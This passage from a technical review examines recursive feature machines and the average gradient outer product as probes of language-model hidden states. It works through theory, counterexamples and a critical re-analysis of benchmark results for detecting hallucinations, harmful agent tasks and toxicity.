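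Their closest matches come from networks trained on photographs of faces to detect a five o'clock shadow, a necktie, a smile or rosy cheeks. In the first layer of these networks, the correlation between the two matrices was between 0.970 and 0.998. An RFM found much the same features without a network. On twelve face tasks, the top eigenvector of its matrix $M$ had a correlation above 0.99 with the top eigenvector of the network's $W^\top W$. The ansatz fits best when a network's weights start near zero. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) treats small starting weights as the condition for it to hold.

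The proofs cover much less than the experiments. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the ansatz in restricted cases, such as a network trained on a single example from zero weights. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, worked out the power for linear networks, which multiply the input by $L$ weight matrices with no nonlinear step in between. If adjacent layers start out balanced, meaning that $W_l W_l^\top = W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$, then gradient descent with very small steps keeps them balanced, and the AGOP collapses to a power of the first layer's matrix:

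$$\mathrm{AGOP} = (W_L \cdots W_1)^\top (W_L \cdots W_1) = (W_1^\top W_1)^L .$$

So $s = 1/L$, and no single power fits networks of every depth.

For nonlinear networks they give a counterexample that is small enough to check by hand. Let $f(x) = \max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2)$, with inputs equally likely to fall in each quadrant. A network with two hidden units computes this function with $W = I$, so $W^\top W = I$. The gradient is $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,0)$, depending on the quadrant, and therefore

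$$\mathrm{AGOP} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The AGOP's eigenvalues are $\tfrac34$ and $\tfrac14$, so no positive power of it is proportional to the identity. Adding a third hidden unit with weights $(1,1)$ makes the ansatz hold exactly, even though the unit has no effect on the output.

In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) constructed a failure that matters more for probing because it comes from averaging over the data. Their label is $0.02\,x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4$. Nearly all the examples are at the point $(1,1,0,0)$, where the label's gradient is $(0.02, 0.02, 0, 0)$, and about one in 100,000 comes from a spread of other points. The AGOP therefore concentrates on $x_1$ and $x_2$, while the network needs most of its weight on $x_3$ and $x_4$, whose product has a coefficient fifty times as large. The cosine similarity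 between the AGOP and $W^\top W$ was below 0.068. An RFM probe also averages over its training prompts, so if most of them are of one kind, its top direction mainly reflects what changes the score on that kind.

They propose a replacement for the ansatz that must hold whenever training with weight decay (a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights) has converged. Setting the gradient of the penalised loss to zero and multiplying by $W^\top$ gives

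$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n (\nabla_h \ell_i)\, h_i^\top ,$$

where $h_i$ is the layer's input on example $i$ and $\ell_i$ is the loss. On the constructed data this matched the weights with a cosine similarity of 0.994. But when they built an RFM on this matrix instead of the AGOP, average accuracy over 120 tabular datasets hardly changed (85.2%, against 85.1% with the AGOP), and both versions beat a plain Laplace kernel. An RFM can evidently be useful whether or not the ansatz is exactly right.

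An accurate predictor can also have a misleading AGOP. Tansley and colleagues consider labels of the form $\tfrac{1}{n}\cos(n^2 x_1) + x_2$. With $n = 10$, the first term is a ripple that never exceeds 0.1, so predicting $x_2$ alone is nearly right. But the ripple's squared slope averages about 50, compared with 1 for $x_2$, so the AGOP's top direction is $x_1$. A narrow-bandwidth kernel probe that fits label noise could produce similar ripples.

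### Labels that depend on a few directions

An RFM should beat both a linear predictor and a plain kernel when the label depends on only a few directions, but nonlinearly. Statisticians call this a multi-index model:

$$y = g(Ux) + \text{noise},$$

where $U$ has $r$ orthonormal rows, $r$ is much smaller than the input dimension $d$, and $g$ can be any function of the $r$ projections. A linear predictor can fail because of the shape of $g$. A plain kernel can represent $g$, but it has to learn in all $d$ dimensions, most of which are irrelevant.

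Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, proved that the AGOP can find the relevant directions with far fewer examples than the kernel needs to predict well. A fixed kernel needs on the order of $d^{\,q}$ examples to learn a polynomial of degree $q$. With $d^{\,p+\delta}$ examples, where $p$ is a whole number smaller than $q$ and $\delta$ is between 0 and 1, it learns only the part of the polynomial up to degree $p$. If that part varies along all $r$ relevant directions, the top $r$ eigenvectors of the AGOP approximately span the relevant subspace.

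They tested two functions with $d = 100$. The first is $z + (z^4 - 6z^2 + 3)/\sqrt{24}$, where $z$ is the projection onto one hidden direction. Ignoring constants, the theorem requires somewhat more than 100 examples to find the direction, whereas a fixed kernel would need about $100^4$, or 100 million, to predict accurately. Linear regression would also find this direction, since the label includes $z$ itself, so an RFM's advantage over linear regression would be in fitting the curve.

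The second function is $z_1 z_2 + \tfrac12 (z_1^2 - 1)(z_2^2 - 1)$. It has no linear part, so linear regression cannot recover the plane of $z_1$ and $z_2$, but the AGOP can do so from somewhat more than $100^2$ examples. In experiments on both functions, the AGOP of the first fit became accurate while the test error was still large, and further rounds improved both the AGOP and the test error.

The theorem's assumptions do not closely match the conditions of probing. The theorem assumes that each input coordinate is independently $+1$ or $-1$, that no coordinate carries too much of the relevant subspace, and that the kernel is a smooth function of the inner product. The Laplace kernel violates the smoothness condition because it has a sharp peak, although Zhu and colleagues included it in their experiments. They proved that the first round stretches the relevant directions relative to the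 others, but it is still a conjecture that the second fit then needs fewer examples.

The sample sizes are a bigger obstacle. A probe trained on 400 prompts with 4,096 coordinates has fewer examples than dimensions, so the theorem gives no guarantee, even for a linear concept. For a concept encoded as a product, the relevant number is $d^2$, or about 17 million. Hidden states may vary mostly along far fewer than 4,096 directions, which would lower these numbers by an amount that has to be measured.

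RFMs can do better than these exponents suggest. Boix-Adsera and colleagues used inputs with 50 coordinates and a label that is 1 when the product of $k$ of them is positive. Within five rounds, RFMs found the right coordinates from 500 examples for $k = 2$, 5,000 for $k = 3$ and 50,000 for $k = 4$. The last figure is far below $50^4$, or 6.25 million, though the number of examples used still grew tenfold with each extra coordinate. On the 121 tabular tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the RFM's advantage over the plain Laplace kernel appeared mainly on the larger datasets.

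### Modular arithmetic

Some labels depend on many directions at once. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained RFMs on arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, which keeps only the remainder after division by $p$. They encoded each number as a list of $p$ entries, all zero except a single 1. For $p = 3$, the sum $1 + 2 = 0$ has the input $(0,1,0,0,0,1)$ and the label $(1,0,0)$. Their main experiments used $p = 61$, so each input had 122 coordinates, and they trained on a random subset of the possible pairs. Without ridge regularization, the RFM fitted its training labels exactly in every round.

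With a quadratic kernel, test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. Neural networks trained on these tasks show a similar delay, known as grokking. An RFM has no neural network and doesn't use gradient descent, so delayed generalisation requires neither.

The matrix $M$ changed steadily from the start, unlike the test accuracy. For addition and subtraction, it became a set of blocks whose entries are constant along each diagonal, with the diagonals wrapping around at the edges. The entry linking two numbers therefore depends only on their difference (or, in a mirrored version, on their sum), which is the symmetry of the task. For multiplication and division, the same pattern appeared once Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. When they transformed the inputs of an ordinary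 kernel machine with a random matrix of this form, it learned the tasks easily, so the pattern alone seems to be enough. Neural networks that solved the tasks had also learned this pattern.

These matrices are not low-rank, so keeping only the top eigenvector, as much of the work on language models does, would discard most of what the RFM had learned. Stopping early would be just as harmful. The probes that separated Isaac Newton from Cam Newton ran for eight rounds, and an RFM stopped after eight rounds on modular arithmetic would appear to have found nothing.

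Perfect accuracy does not determine a unique matrix either. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained an RFM and their variant of it on the same split of the addition task. Both reached 100% accuracy on the test pairs, but with different matrices.

### Noisy labels, missing examples and other encodings

RFMs match neural networks on clean modular arithmetic, but Pasternak found that they fall behind when the training labels are noisy. He replaced between 2% and 32% of the labels with wrong ones, again with $p = 61$ and half of all pairs for training. The networks' test accuracy stayed above 80%, while the RFMs' accuracy collapsed. At 32% noise, the gap was 68 percentage points.

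To find the cause, Pasternak trained a Laplace kernel on the first-layer outputs of a network that had learned from data with 16% noise. This kernel was almost perfectly accurate at every noise level and more accurate than the network. Using random features with the diagonal pattern also helped a lot. Kernel regression can therefore work despite the wrong labels if it has good features, and the weak step is learning those features through the AGOP.

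Sampling the training pairs with replacement, which repeated some and left out others, also hurt the RFMs badly but barely affected the networks. Pasternak, who had first suspected class imbalance, found that removing the duplicates made almost no difference and that accuracy rose roughly in line with the number of distinct pairs. He also encoded each number by its remainders when divided by 3, 5 and 7, which shortened the input from 122 coordinates to 42. Both methods struggled with this encoding, though the networks did somewhat better, and first-layer features explained only part of the gap.

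His modified method, K-Inverse-RFM, multiplies the labels by the inverse of the kernel matrix (or another power of it) before fitting, and averages the AGOP over several rounds. It closed 64% of the label-noise gap on average. But he gave it a ridge of 0.01 and the standard RFM a ridge of 0.00001. The smaller ridge lets the standard RFM fit wrong labels almost exactly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the ridge, and a probe with a well-tuned ridge might tolerate noise better than these results suggest. All the tasks were mathematical, and the networks were small and feedforward.

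Label noise is still a realistic concern for probes, because labels based on an added instruction are wrong whenever the instruction fails to elicit the concept.

### Exact dynamics of linear RFMs

An RFM uses the same examples in every round, so an error in the first AGOP could grow as later rounds build on it. In *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) showed that this does not happen in a simplified setting. Their predictor is linear with vector outputs, and the labels are $y = Ex + \xi$, where $E$ is an unknown low-rank $d \times d$ matrix and $\xi$ is noise. The inputs are isotropic (uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance) and sub-Gaussian (extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution, up to scale).

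In round $t$, the linear RFM fits a ridge regression on the transformed inputs $B_t x$. Call the resulting predictor $F_t$. Its AGOP is $F_t^\top F_t$, and the next transformation is

$$B_{t+1} = (F_t^\top F_t + \epsilon I)^{1/4},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that stops any direction from disappearing. With unlimited data, the first update finds exactly the directions on which the labels depend, and later rounds only reweight them. If $\sigma$ is the true strength of one such direction (a singular value of $E$), its fitted strength $f_t$ follows

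$$f_0 = \frac{\sigma}{1+\lambda}, \qquad f_{t+1} = \frac{\sigma \sqrt{f_t^2 + \epsilon}}{\sqrt{f_t^2 + \epsilon} + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a strong direction and a weak one develop as follows:

| Round | True strength 2 | True strength 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ridge regression) | 1.33 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.45 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Limit | 1.50 | 0.01 |

Ridge regression shrinks the strong and weak directions by the same proportion. The linear RFM ends up subtracting about $\lambda$ from the strong direction and nearly eliminating the weak one, which produces a low-rank predictor. This helps if weak directions are noise but hurts if they carry signal. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2025) had earlier connected linear RFMs to low-rank matrix recovery, but only for noiseless data that the predictor fits exactly.

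The main result bounds the error caused by limited data. Once $n$ exceeds a constant multiple of $d$, the matrices $B_t$ and $F_t$ stay, with high probability, within a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$ of their unlimited-data values in all rounds at once, so the errors do not build up. Cheng and colleagues saw the error decline similarly with $n$ when they predicted a word in web text from its neighbours using about a billion examples, even though such inputs are neither independent nor isotropic.

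Little of this theory applies directly to the RFMs used as probes. With a Laplace kernel, the gradient varies between inputs, so the simple recursion no longer applies, and Cheng and colleagues leave nonlinear predictors as an open problem. They also leave correlated inputs open, because the learned directions may then rotate between rounds instead of only changing in weight. A few hundred prompts are also too few for a bound that requires $n$ to exceed a multiple of $d$. Where the theory does apply, an RFM adds little for a single concept, because ridge regression finds the same direction with unlimited data.

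### Directions a label depends on and directions a model uses

An RFM probe that recovers the right directions has learned how the researcher's label depends on the hidden state, but the model may not use those directions. The neural feature ansatz doesn't show that it does, because the ansatz relates a network's weights to the gradients of the network's own output, while a probe's AGOP is computed from the gradients of a separate predictor. Even if the ansatz held exactly throughout a language model, the model's AGOP could be quite different from the probe's.

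The three-unit network from the first section shows how much the direction an RFM recovers can differ from what the network uses. Its units hold $u_1 = i + j$, $u_2 = i + j + k$ and $u_3 = k$, and its output is $u_2$. Suppose an RFM learns to predict $i + j$ perfectly from all three units. Because $u_1 - u_2 + u_3$ is always zero, the training examples never vary along $(1, -1, 1)$, so the direction the RFM returns has no component along it. The only remaining direction that gives the label is $(2, 1, -1)$, up to scale. This direction is correct, since $(2u_1 + u_2 - u_3)/3$ equals $i + j$ for every input, but its largest entry belongs to $u_1$, which does not affect the network's output. Overwriting $u_1$ would therefore change the RFM's score but not the output.

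## Detection benchmarks: RFM probes against linear probes

Most of the evidence on how well RFM probes detect concepts in large language models comes from a single study. Beaglehole and colleagues posted *Aggregate and conquer* in February 2025 and retitled it *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* that May. *Science* published the study in February 2026, as MIT News reported. The original subtitle included the phrase "combining nonlinear predictors over multiple layers", whereas the later abstract describes a way to extract linear representations of concepts. This is mostly a change of emphasis, because the team used the RFM, a nonlinear predictor, mainly to find directions, and the first version already concluded that the results support the linear representation hypothesis. All the scores below come from that first version.

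### Benchmarks and competing detectors

The study has seven detection tasks, two of them from HaluEval, a collection of correct and fabricated answers.

| Task | What the detector has to recognise | Test prompts | Random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Fabricated answers to questions | 3,997 | 5 |
| HaluEval (general) | Fabricated content in replies to general queries | 2,254 | 5 |
| FAVA | Texts with at least one hallucination | 100 | 20 |
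| HaluEval-Wild | Which of six types a query belongs to | 50 | 20 |
| AgentHarm | Harmful tasks for AI agents | 352 | 1 |
| ToxicChat | Toxic messages from users | Benchmark's own test set | 5 |
| TruthGen | Whether a statement is true | 474 | 5 |

The AgentHarm figure follows from the published accuracies, which are all multiples of 1/352. HaluEval-Wild contains six types of queries that tend to induce hallucinations, including queries that need complex reasoning and queries that contain errors. A probe can do well on it without detecting any hallucinations.

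Beaglehole and colleagues took hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B for all seven tasks, and from Llama 3.3 70B for the last three. They compared eight trained detectors on each of the 17 combinations of model and task. Three detectors use the best single layer, with an RFM, linear regression or logistic regression as the probe. The other five aggregate all the layers, with these pairings of layer probe and aggregator: RFM/RFM, RFM/linear, linear/RFM, linear/linear and logistic/logistic.

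The comparison also included LAT, which applies PCA to differences between paired hidden states, LLM-Check, an existing hallucination detector, and language models used as judges. The judge, either the model that supplied the hidden states or OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered a question such as whether a response was factual.

The trained detectors usually beat the judges easily. On HaluEval, with Llama 3.1 8B, the best detector had an F1 of 0.939, against 0.661 for GPT-4o and 0.525 for Llama itself. But the detectors had between 64 and several thousand labelled examples and the judges had none, so some of the gap must come from the labels. The detectors also did not always score highest. On FAVA, GPT-4o's F1 of 0.660 was slightly above the best detector's 0.652, and on ToxicChat a T5 model fine-tuned for that benchmark scored 0.772, against 0.754 for the best probe.

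The judges have little bearing on whether an RFM is a better probe than linear regression. For hallucination detection, the team points out that an RFM was part of the best activation-based detector on every dataset when the better of the two models is used for each. In 13 of all 17 combinations, an RFM was part of the best of the eight trained detectors. This is weaker support than it sounds, because four of the eight include an RFM, so one of those four would be best about half the time even if all eight were equally good.

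### Separating the RFM from layer aggregation

The F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B show how much depends on the task:

| Task | RFM, one layer | Linear, one layer | Logistic, one layer | RFM/ linear | Linear/ linear | Logistic/ logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.934 |
| HaluEval (general) | 0.669 | 0.617 | 0.244 | 0.721 | 0.711 | 0.638 |
| FAVA | 0.614 | 0.603 | 0.235 | 0.652 | 0.620 | 0.355 |
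| HaluEval-Wild | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.658 | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.650 |
| AgentHarm | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.564 | 0.815 | 0.798 | 0.720 |
| ToxicChat | 0.566 | 0.648 | 0.609 | 0.645 | 0.687 | 0.682 |
| TruthGen | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.890 | 0.884 | 0.874 |

On HaluEval, the RFM was the worst of the three probes with a single layer but the best with aggregation, scoring 0.939 for RFM/RFM against 0.931 for linear/linear. Replacing the RFM aggregator with linear regression lowers the score by only 0.001. Since the resulting RFM/linear probe is a linear function of the hidden states, the HaluEval results provide almost no evidence that detection needs a nonlinear probe. At most, they suggest that ordinary regression on one layer at a time finds slightly worse directions than the RFM does.

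The full set of scores allows four comparisons that each change one part of the detector. The numbers below are medians over the 17 combinations.

| Change | F1 improved in | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| One layer: linear regression to RFM | 12 of 17 | +0.011 |
| Linear regression: one layer to all layers (linear/linear) | 13 of 17 | +0.017 |
| Linear aggregator: linear-regression directions to RFM directions | 12 of 17 | +0.008 |
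| Linear-regression directions: linear aggregator to RFM aggregator | 6 of 17 | −0.003 |

Aggregation typically adds about twice as much as RFM directions do once a linear aggregator is in place. Both gains are small compared with the differences between tasks. The 17 combinations also share datasets and prompts, so 12 out of 17 is weaker evidence than it would be from independent trials. Including logistic regression complicates the comparison further, because the single-layer RFM wins nine times, ties once and loses seven times against the better of the two linear probes in each combination.

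The last row is the most direct evidence about nonlinear structure. In most cases the RFM aggregator did slightly worse than the linear one. This doesn't rule out nonlinear information elsewhere in the hidden state, because the aggregator receives only one projection per layer on the binary tasks. It also usually has fewer labels to train on than the layer probes. But if the projections had a strong nonlinear relation to these labels, the RFM aggregator should have beaten the linear one more often.

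The gain from aggregation may not come only from the extra layers, because aggregation also uses extra labels. The layer probes learn from the training set, and the aggregator then learns from the labels in the validation set. This matters for the general HaluEval task, where Beaglehole and colleagues trained the layer probes on question answering and transferred their directions to replies to general queries, but trained the aggregator on labelled replies to general queries. The increase for linear regression, from 0.617 with one layer to 0.711 with all of them, therefore combines the benefit of more layers with the benefit of about 2,250 labels from the target data. Refitting a single layer's weight and cut-off on those labels would separate the two effects.

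### AgentHarm and ToxicChat

The largest win for the RFM is on AgentHarm with Llama 3.3 70B. On a single layer, F1 was 0.850 for the RFM, 0.731 for logistic regression and 0.669 for linear regression. A badly placed threshold can cause gaps like these, and accuracy and F1 together help to check for it. F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by that same quantity plus the number of errors. Rearranging gives the share of all test prompts that a detector correctly flagged:

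$$\text{true positives} = \frac{F_1 \times (1 - \text{accuracy})}{2\,(1 - F_1)} .$$

The published scores imply that about half the 352 prompts are harmful. Taking the number as 176, the detectors' results were:

| Detector (Llama 3.3 70B) | Harmful prompts caught | Harmful prompts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, one layer | 147 | 29 | 23 |
| Linear regression, one layer | 113 | 63 | 49 |
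| Logistic regression, one layer | 110 | 66 | 15 |
| Linear/linear | 141 | 35 | 25 |

The RFM missed fewer harmful prompts and raised fewer false alarms than single-layer linear regression. Moving the RFM's threshold cannot account for both improvements, so the RFM separated the prompts better. The comparison with logistic regression is less clear. Logistic regression missed many more harmful prompts than the RFM but raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that a lower threshold would have brought its score closer to the RFM's.

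Aggregating across layers removes most of the RFM's advantage over linear detectors. Linear/linear reached an F1 of 0.825 and got 292 prompts right, compared with 296 for RFM/linear and 300 for the single-layer RFM. So linear detectors could extract nearly all of this information too, provided they had access to every layer.

AgentHarm also has very few labels. Beaglehole and colleagues used its small validation set for both training and tuning, which is probably what they mean when they say the method works with as few as 64 labelled prompts. Holding out a fifth of 64 prompts would leave about 13 for choosing the penalty and, for the RFM, the bandwidth. The RFM's way of choosing a direction may generalize better than ridge regression's with so few examples in thousands of dimensions, or a different 64 prompts might have changed the ranking. They ran this benchmark on one split and report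 no spread, so the data can't distinguish these explanations. The gaps were narrower with the two smaller models: the RFM's F1 was 0.031 higher than linear regression's on Llama 3.1 8B, and it tied with logistic regression on Gemma 2.

On ToxicChat, by contrast, single-layer linear regression beat the RFM on all three models, by 0.082 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.048 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.045 on Gemma 2. The reported spreads are mostly between 0.014 and 0.021, though the RFM's spread on Llama 3.1 8B is 0.054. An unlucky split probably doesn't explain losses of similar size on three different models.

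Toxic messages make up only about 5–8% of this test set, which makes F1 sensitive to the threshold. On Llama 3.1 8B, the toxic messages that the RFM caught made up about 3.1% of all test prompts, compared with 3.8% for linear regression. The RFM may have ranked the messages worse, or its threshold may have led it to flag too few. Its accuracy was also lower by about half a percentage point, so the threshold does not easily explain the gap.

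The same calculation casts doubt on the one case where a nonlinear aggregator appears to help a lot. On ToxicChat with Llama 3.1 8B, linear/RFM had an F1 of 0.729 and linear/linear had 0.687. But their accuracies were 96.23% and 96.19%, so they made almost the same number of errors. The RFM aggregator caught more toxic messages, but it also raised nearly as many extra false alarms as it made extra detections. Lowering the linear aggregator's threshold might have had much the same effect.

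### Margins, spreads and suspicious entries

The HaluEval test set is large enough for small differences to be meaningful. RFM/RFM classified 93.8% of prompts correctly and linear/linear 92.9%, a difference of about 36 prompts, with spreads across splits of only 0.1 or 0.2 points. RFM/RFM's advantage over logistic/logistic was smaller, at 0.3 points, or about 12 prompts. On Gemma 2, logistic/logistic was the best detector on this task, with an F1 of 0.922 against 0.920 for RFM/RFM.

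On HaluEval-Wild, the best single-layer RFM reached 70.2% accuracy and the best single-layer logistic regression reached 67.9%. That difference is about one query per split, since a single query changes accuracy by two points, and each score varied by around five points between splits. Averaging over 20 splits makes the means steadier, but the splits are not independent because they reuse the same small pool of queries. The spread of the difference between two probes on the same split would help, but the tables don't report it. FAVA has the same problem, with 100 texts per split. The three single-layer probes tied on TruthGen with Llama 3.3 70B, scoring 0.909, 0.907 and 0.907 with spreads of around 0.01.

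A few entries also look like copying errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on HaluEval-Wild, RFM/linear and linear/linear have the same accuracy, the same F1 and the same two spreads, to the last digit. So do linear/RFM and logistic/logistic. Different detectors would hardly ever agree that closely over 20 random splits, and on Gemma 2 the F1 scores of the first pair differ by 0.091. On FAVA, RFM/RFM and RFM/linear are identical in the same way, and GPT-4o has identical scores on the two HaluEval tasks. One pair of scores is simply impossible. As a judge on TruthGen, Gemma 2 has an accuracy of 51.9% and an F1 of 0.887. Even if every correct answer were a true positive, F1 at that accuracy could be no higher than

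$$\frac{2 \times 0.519}{2 \times 0.519 + 0.481} = 0.683 .$$

The HaluEval-Wild results for Llama are therefore weak evidence about probes. The main HaluEval comparison and the AgentHarm counts are unaffected, and they are consistent with each other.

### Thresholds and the low logistic scores

With a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, logistic regression had an F1 score of only 0.244 on the general HaluEval task and 0.235 on FAVA, whereas the other two probes scored above 0.6 on both. Yet it was the best single-layer probe on the original HaluEval task. It did poorly when the test data differed from the training data, probably because of its classification threshold.

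On the general HaluEval task, the formula above gives these shares of replies correctly flagged as hallucinated:

| Detector (Llama 3.1 8B) | Accuracy | F1 | Correctly flagged, as share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, one layer | 82.0% | 0.669 | 18.2% |
| Linear regression, one layer | 78.6% | 0.617 | 17.2% |
| Logistic regression, one layer | 71.0% | 0.244 | 4.7% |
| Logistic/logistic | 81.8% | 0.638 | 16.0% |

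Some detectors correctly flagged at least a fifth of the replies as containing hallucinations, so at least that many do. Single-layer logistic regression correctly flagged only 4.7% of the replies, which is fewer than a quarter of those with hallucinations. The figure rose to 16.0% when the aggregator could use labels from the new data, even though the layer directions still came from question answering. The logistic directions therefore carried information about hallucinations in general replies. A poor cut-off probably explains much of the single-layer failure, though the aggregator also had the advantage of combining layers.

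On FAVA, too, logistic regression seems to have missed hallucinations because its threshold was too strict. Llama's F1 of zero as a judge most likely means that it never answered "yes", so its accuracy of 54.3% implies that 45.7% of the texts contain a hallucination. On that assumption, logistic regression flagged only about 9 or 10 texts in every 100, and between six and seven of those flags were right. The RFM flagged about 48 and was right on 29. Logistic regression missed far more hallucinations but was slightly more precise, at roughly 68% against 60%, which would not be expected of a probe with no information. On Gemma 2, logistic regression's F1 fell to 0.053 because the probe flagged almost nothing.

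Another reason F1 is a poor guide on FAVA is that a detector that flags every text can outscore trained ones. If 45.7% of texts are positive, flagging all of them gives an F1 of 0.627, compared with 0.614 for the single-layer RFM and 0.620 for linear/linear. Accuracy is more informative. Never flagging anything would give 54.3%, while the single-layer RFM had 63.9% and the best aggregated detectors had 68.4%.

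AUROC would settle most of these questions, but the study reports only accuracy and F1. Beaglehole and colleagues also tuned the three probes unequally. They searched over settings for the RFM and linear regression, but left logistic regression at the defaults of scikit-learn, a standard Python library. They raised the default limit on training steps for the aggregator to make sure it converged, but not for the single-layer probes. A large RFM lead over logistic regression in these tables is therefore weak evidence, particularly where linear regression is close to the RFM.

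### Missing comparisons

The tables include no MLP probe, so they don't show whether an RFM beats other nonlinear probes. They also lack a kernel probe without the AGOP, which would have been easy to add because the first round of an RFM is such a probe. Without it, we can't tell how much of a single-layer gain comes from reweighting the directions and how much comes from the Laplace kernel itself.

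The single-layer RFM scores may not come from a nonlinear detector. The appendix describes projecting onto the top one, two, three or six eigenvectors, depending on the task, and then learning a constant. This suggests that the scores come from the projections rather than the kernel predictor. If so, the single-layer comparison is another test of directions. Comparing the kernel predictor with the projections would show whether the nonlinear part of the fit improves detection.

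Another useful baseline would be a regularised linear probe trained on all layers at once. Linear/linear fixes each layer's direction without using the other layers. A joint fit could choose directions that work well together, but it could also overfit a small dataset. Comparing the two would show whether fitting the layers separately helps.

Most of the tasks draw their training and test prompts from the same dataset, so a probe can succeed on them by learning a quirk of the dataset. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and Brzozowski (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that the performance of leading detectors on RAGTruth, another hallucination benchmark, came largely from a spurious correlation in the data. Once they controlled for it, these detectors did no better than supervised linear probes, despite needing extensive tuning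 for each dataset. All the methods they analysed were close to random on data from other distributions. A more flexible probe has more ways to exploit such a correlation, so the RFM's small in-distribution lead on HaluEval is weak evidence that it detects hallucinations better unless the lead also holds on other data.

### Environmental, social and governance texts

However, linear probes had the highest accuracy on all three topics tested in an independent comparison, Hazenoot's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Measuring ESG Content in Financial Text with Frozen LLM Activations*. The task was to detect whether sentences from company reports and news articles concern environmental, social or governance (ESG) matters, with 2,000 expert-labeled sentences for each topic. Hazenoot had expected the RFM to be the strongest method that uses hidden states.

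| Topic | Best linear probe | Best RFM | Text-embedding baseline | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 95.05% | 94.60% | 94.25% | 95.65% |
| Social | 92.40% | 88.60% | 92.45% | 93.41% |
| Governance | 87.55% | 86.60% | 83.55% | 89.66% |

The embedding baseline is a logistic regression on vectors from a model built to represent whole texts, and it matched the best probe on social topics. The RFM results come from a test set of 500 sentences, so each has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.5 points. Only the gap on social topics is clearly larger than that.

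The best linear and RFM results also come from different models. The best RFM scores all used Gemma 4 31B, on which the linear probe ran out of memory, but the linear probe still scored higher using models of 8 or 14 billion parameters. When both methods use Llama 3.1 8B and the linear probe uses the last token's hidden state, the linear probe is more accurate by 4.3 points on environmental topics, 4.4 on social and 0.8 on governance. Its AUROC is also higher, at 0.985 against 0.962, 0.964 against 0.921, and 0.913 against 0.877 respectively, and because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, a poor threshold doesn't explain the RFM's weaker results.

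How Hazenoot combined the layers probably matters more. The linear method trains a ridge classifier on each layer, then a logistic regression that learns how much weight to give each one. The RFM method measures the cosine similarity between a sentence's hidden state and the concept vector at every layer and takes the plain average, so an uninformative layer counts as much as the best one. In the terms of the earlier benchmarks, only the linear probe had a trained aggregator. The linear probe also trained on 1,600 sentences per cross-validation fold, while the RFM trained on 1,000 and used another 500 to choose the prompt. The thesis is good evidence that a simple linear pipeline can beat a simple RFM pipeline, but it isn't a clean test of RFM directions against linear ones.

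Hazenoot also averaged the similarities for the top five eigenvectors, which was less accurate than using the first eigenvector alone in 11 of 12 combinations of model and topic. The thesis suggests that later eigenvectors pick up peripheral concepts. The eigenvectors' signs may also contribute, since a plain average can cancel useful signals unless the method first aligns each eigenvector with the labels. A trained aggregator would learn the signs and weights from the data.

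On some topics, the choice of prompt affected accuracy more than the choice of probe. Hazenoot placed each sentence inside a fixed prompt before extracting the hidden states. For governance, the averaged RFM score on Gemma 4 31B had an accuracy of 76.6% with a prompt asking whether the sentence discussed corporate governance. Accuracy rose to 86.0% with a longer prompt that listed examples such as board structures and ethics codes and asked the model to reason step by step. The best linear probe beat the best RFM on that topic by less than one point.

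## Comparisons of linear, MLP and other nonlinear probes

The RFM benchmarks did not include an MLP probe, but several other studies have trained linear and MLP probes on the same hidden states with the same labels. The MLP usually scores a few hundredths higher in AUROC or F1, and sometimes it scores lower. Most of the larger gains have another possible explanation, such as a label that is nonlinear by construction, a badly trained linear probe, or a better way of combining tokens.

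### Medical answers

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested whether probes can tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones. They paired each of 500 exam questions with a right and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every question-answer pair in four styles. Four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters were then given each pair and asked whether the answer was medically correct. The probes used the hidden state of the prompt's last token. The linear probe was a logistic regression, and the MLP had one hidden layer of 128 units. Both were trained only on 800 textbook-style examples, made from 400 of the questions.

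| Style of test questions | Linear AUROC | MLP AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.807 | +0.027 |
| Patient | 0.755 | 0.766 | +0.011 |
| Clinical note | 0.704 | 0.743 | +0.039 |
| Colloquial | 0.723 | 0.738 | +0.015 |
| Mean | 0.741 | 0.763 | +0.023 |

For the last three styles, these scores include rewritten versions of questions the probes had trained on. When Mishra and colleagues tested only on the 100 held-out questions, the mean gain rose to 0.037.

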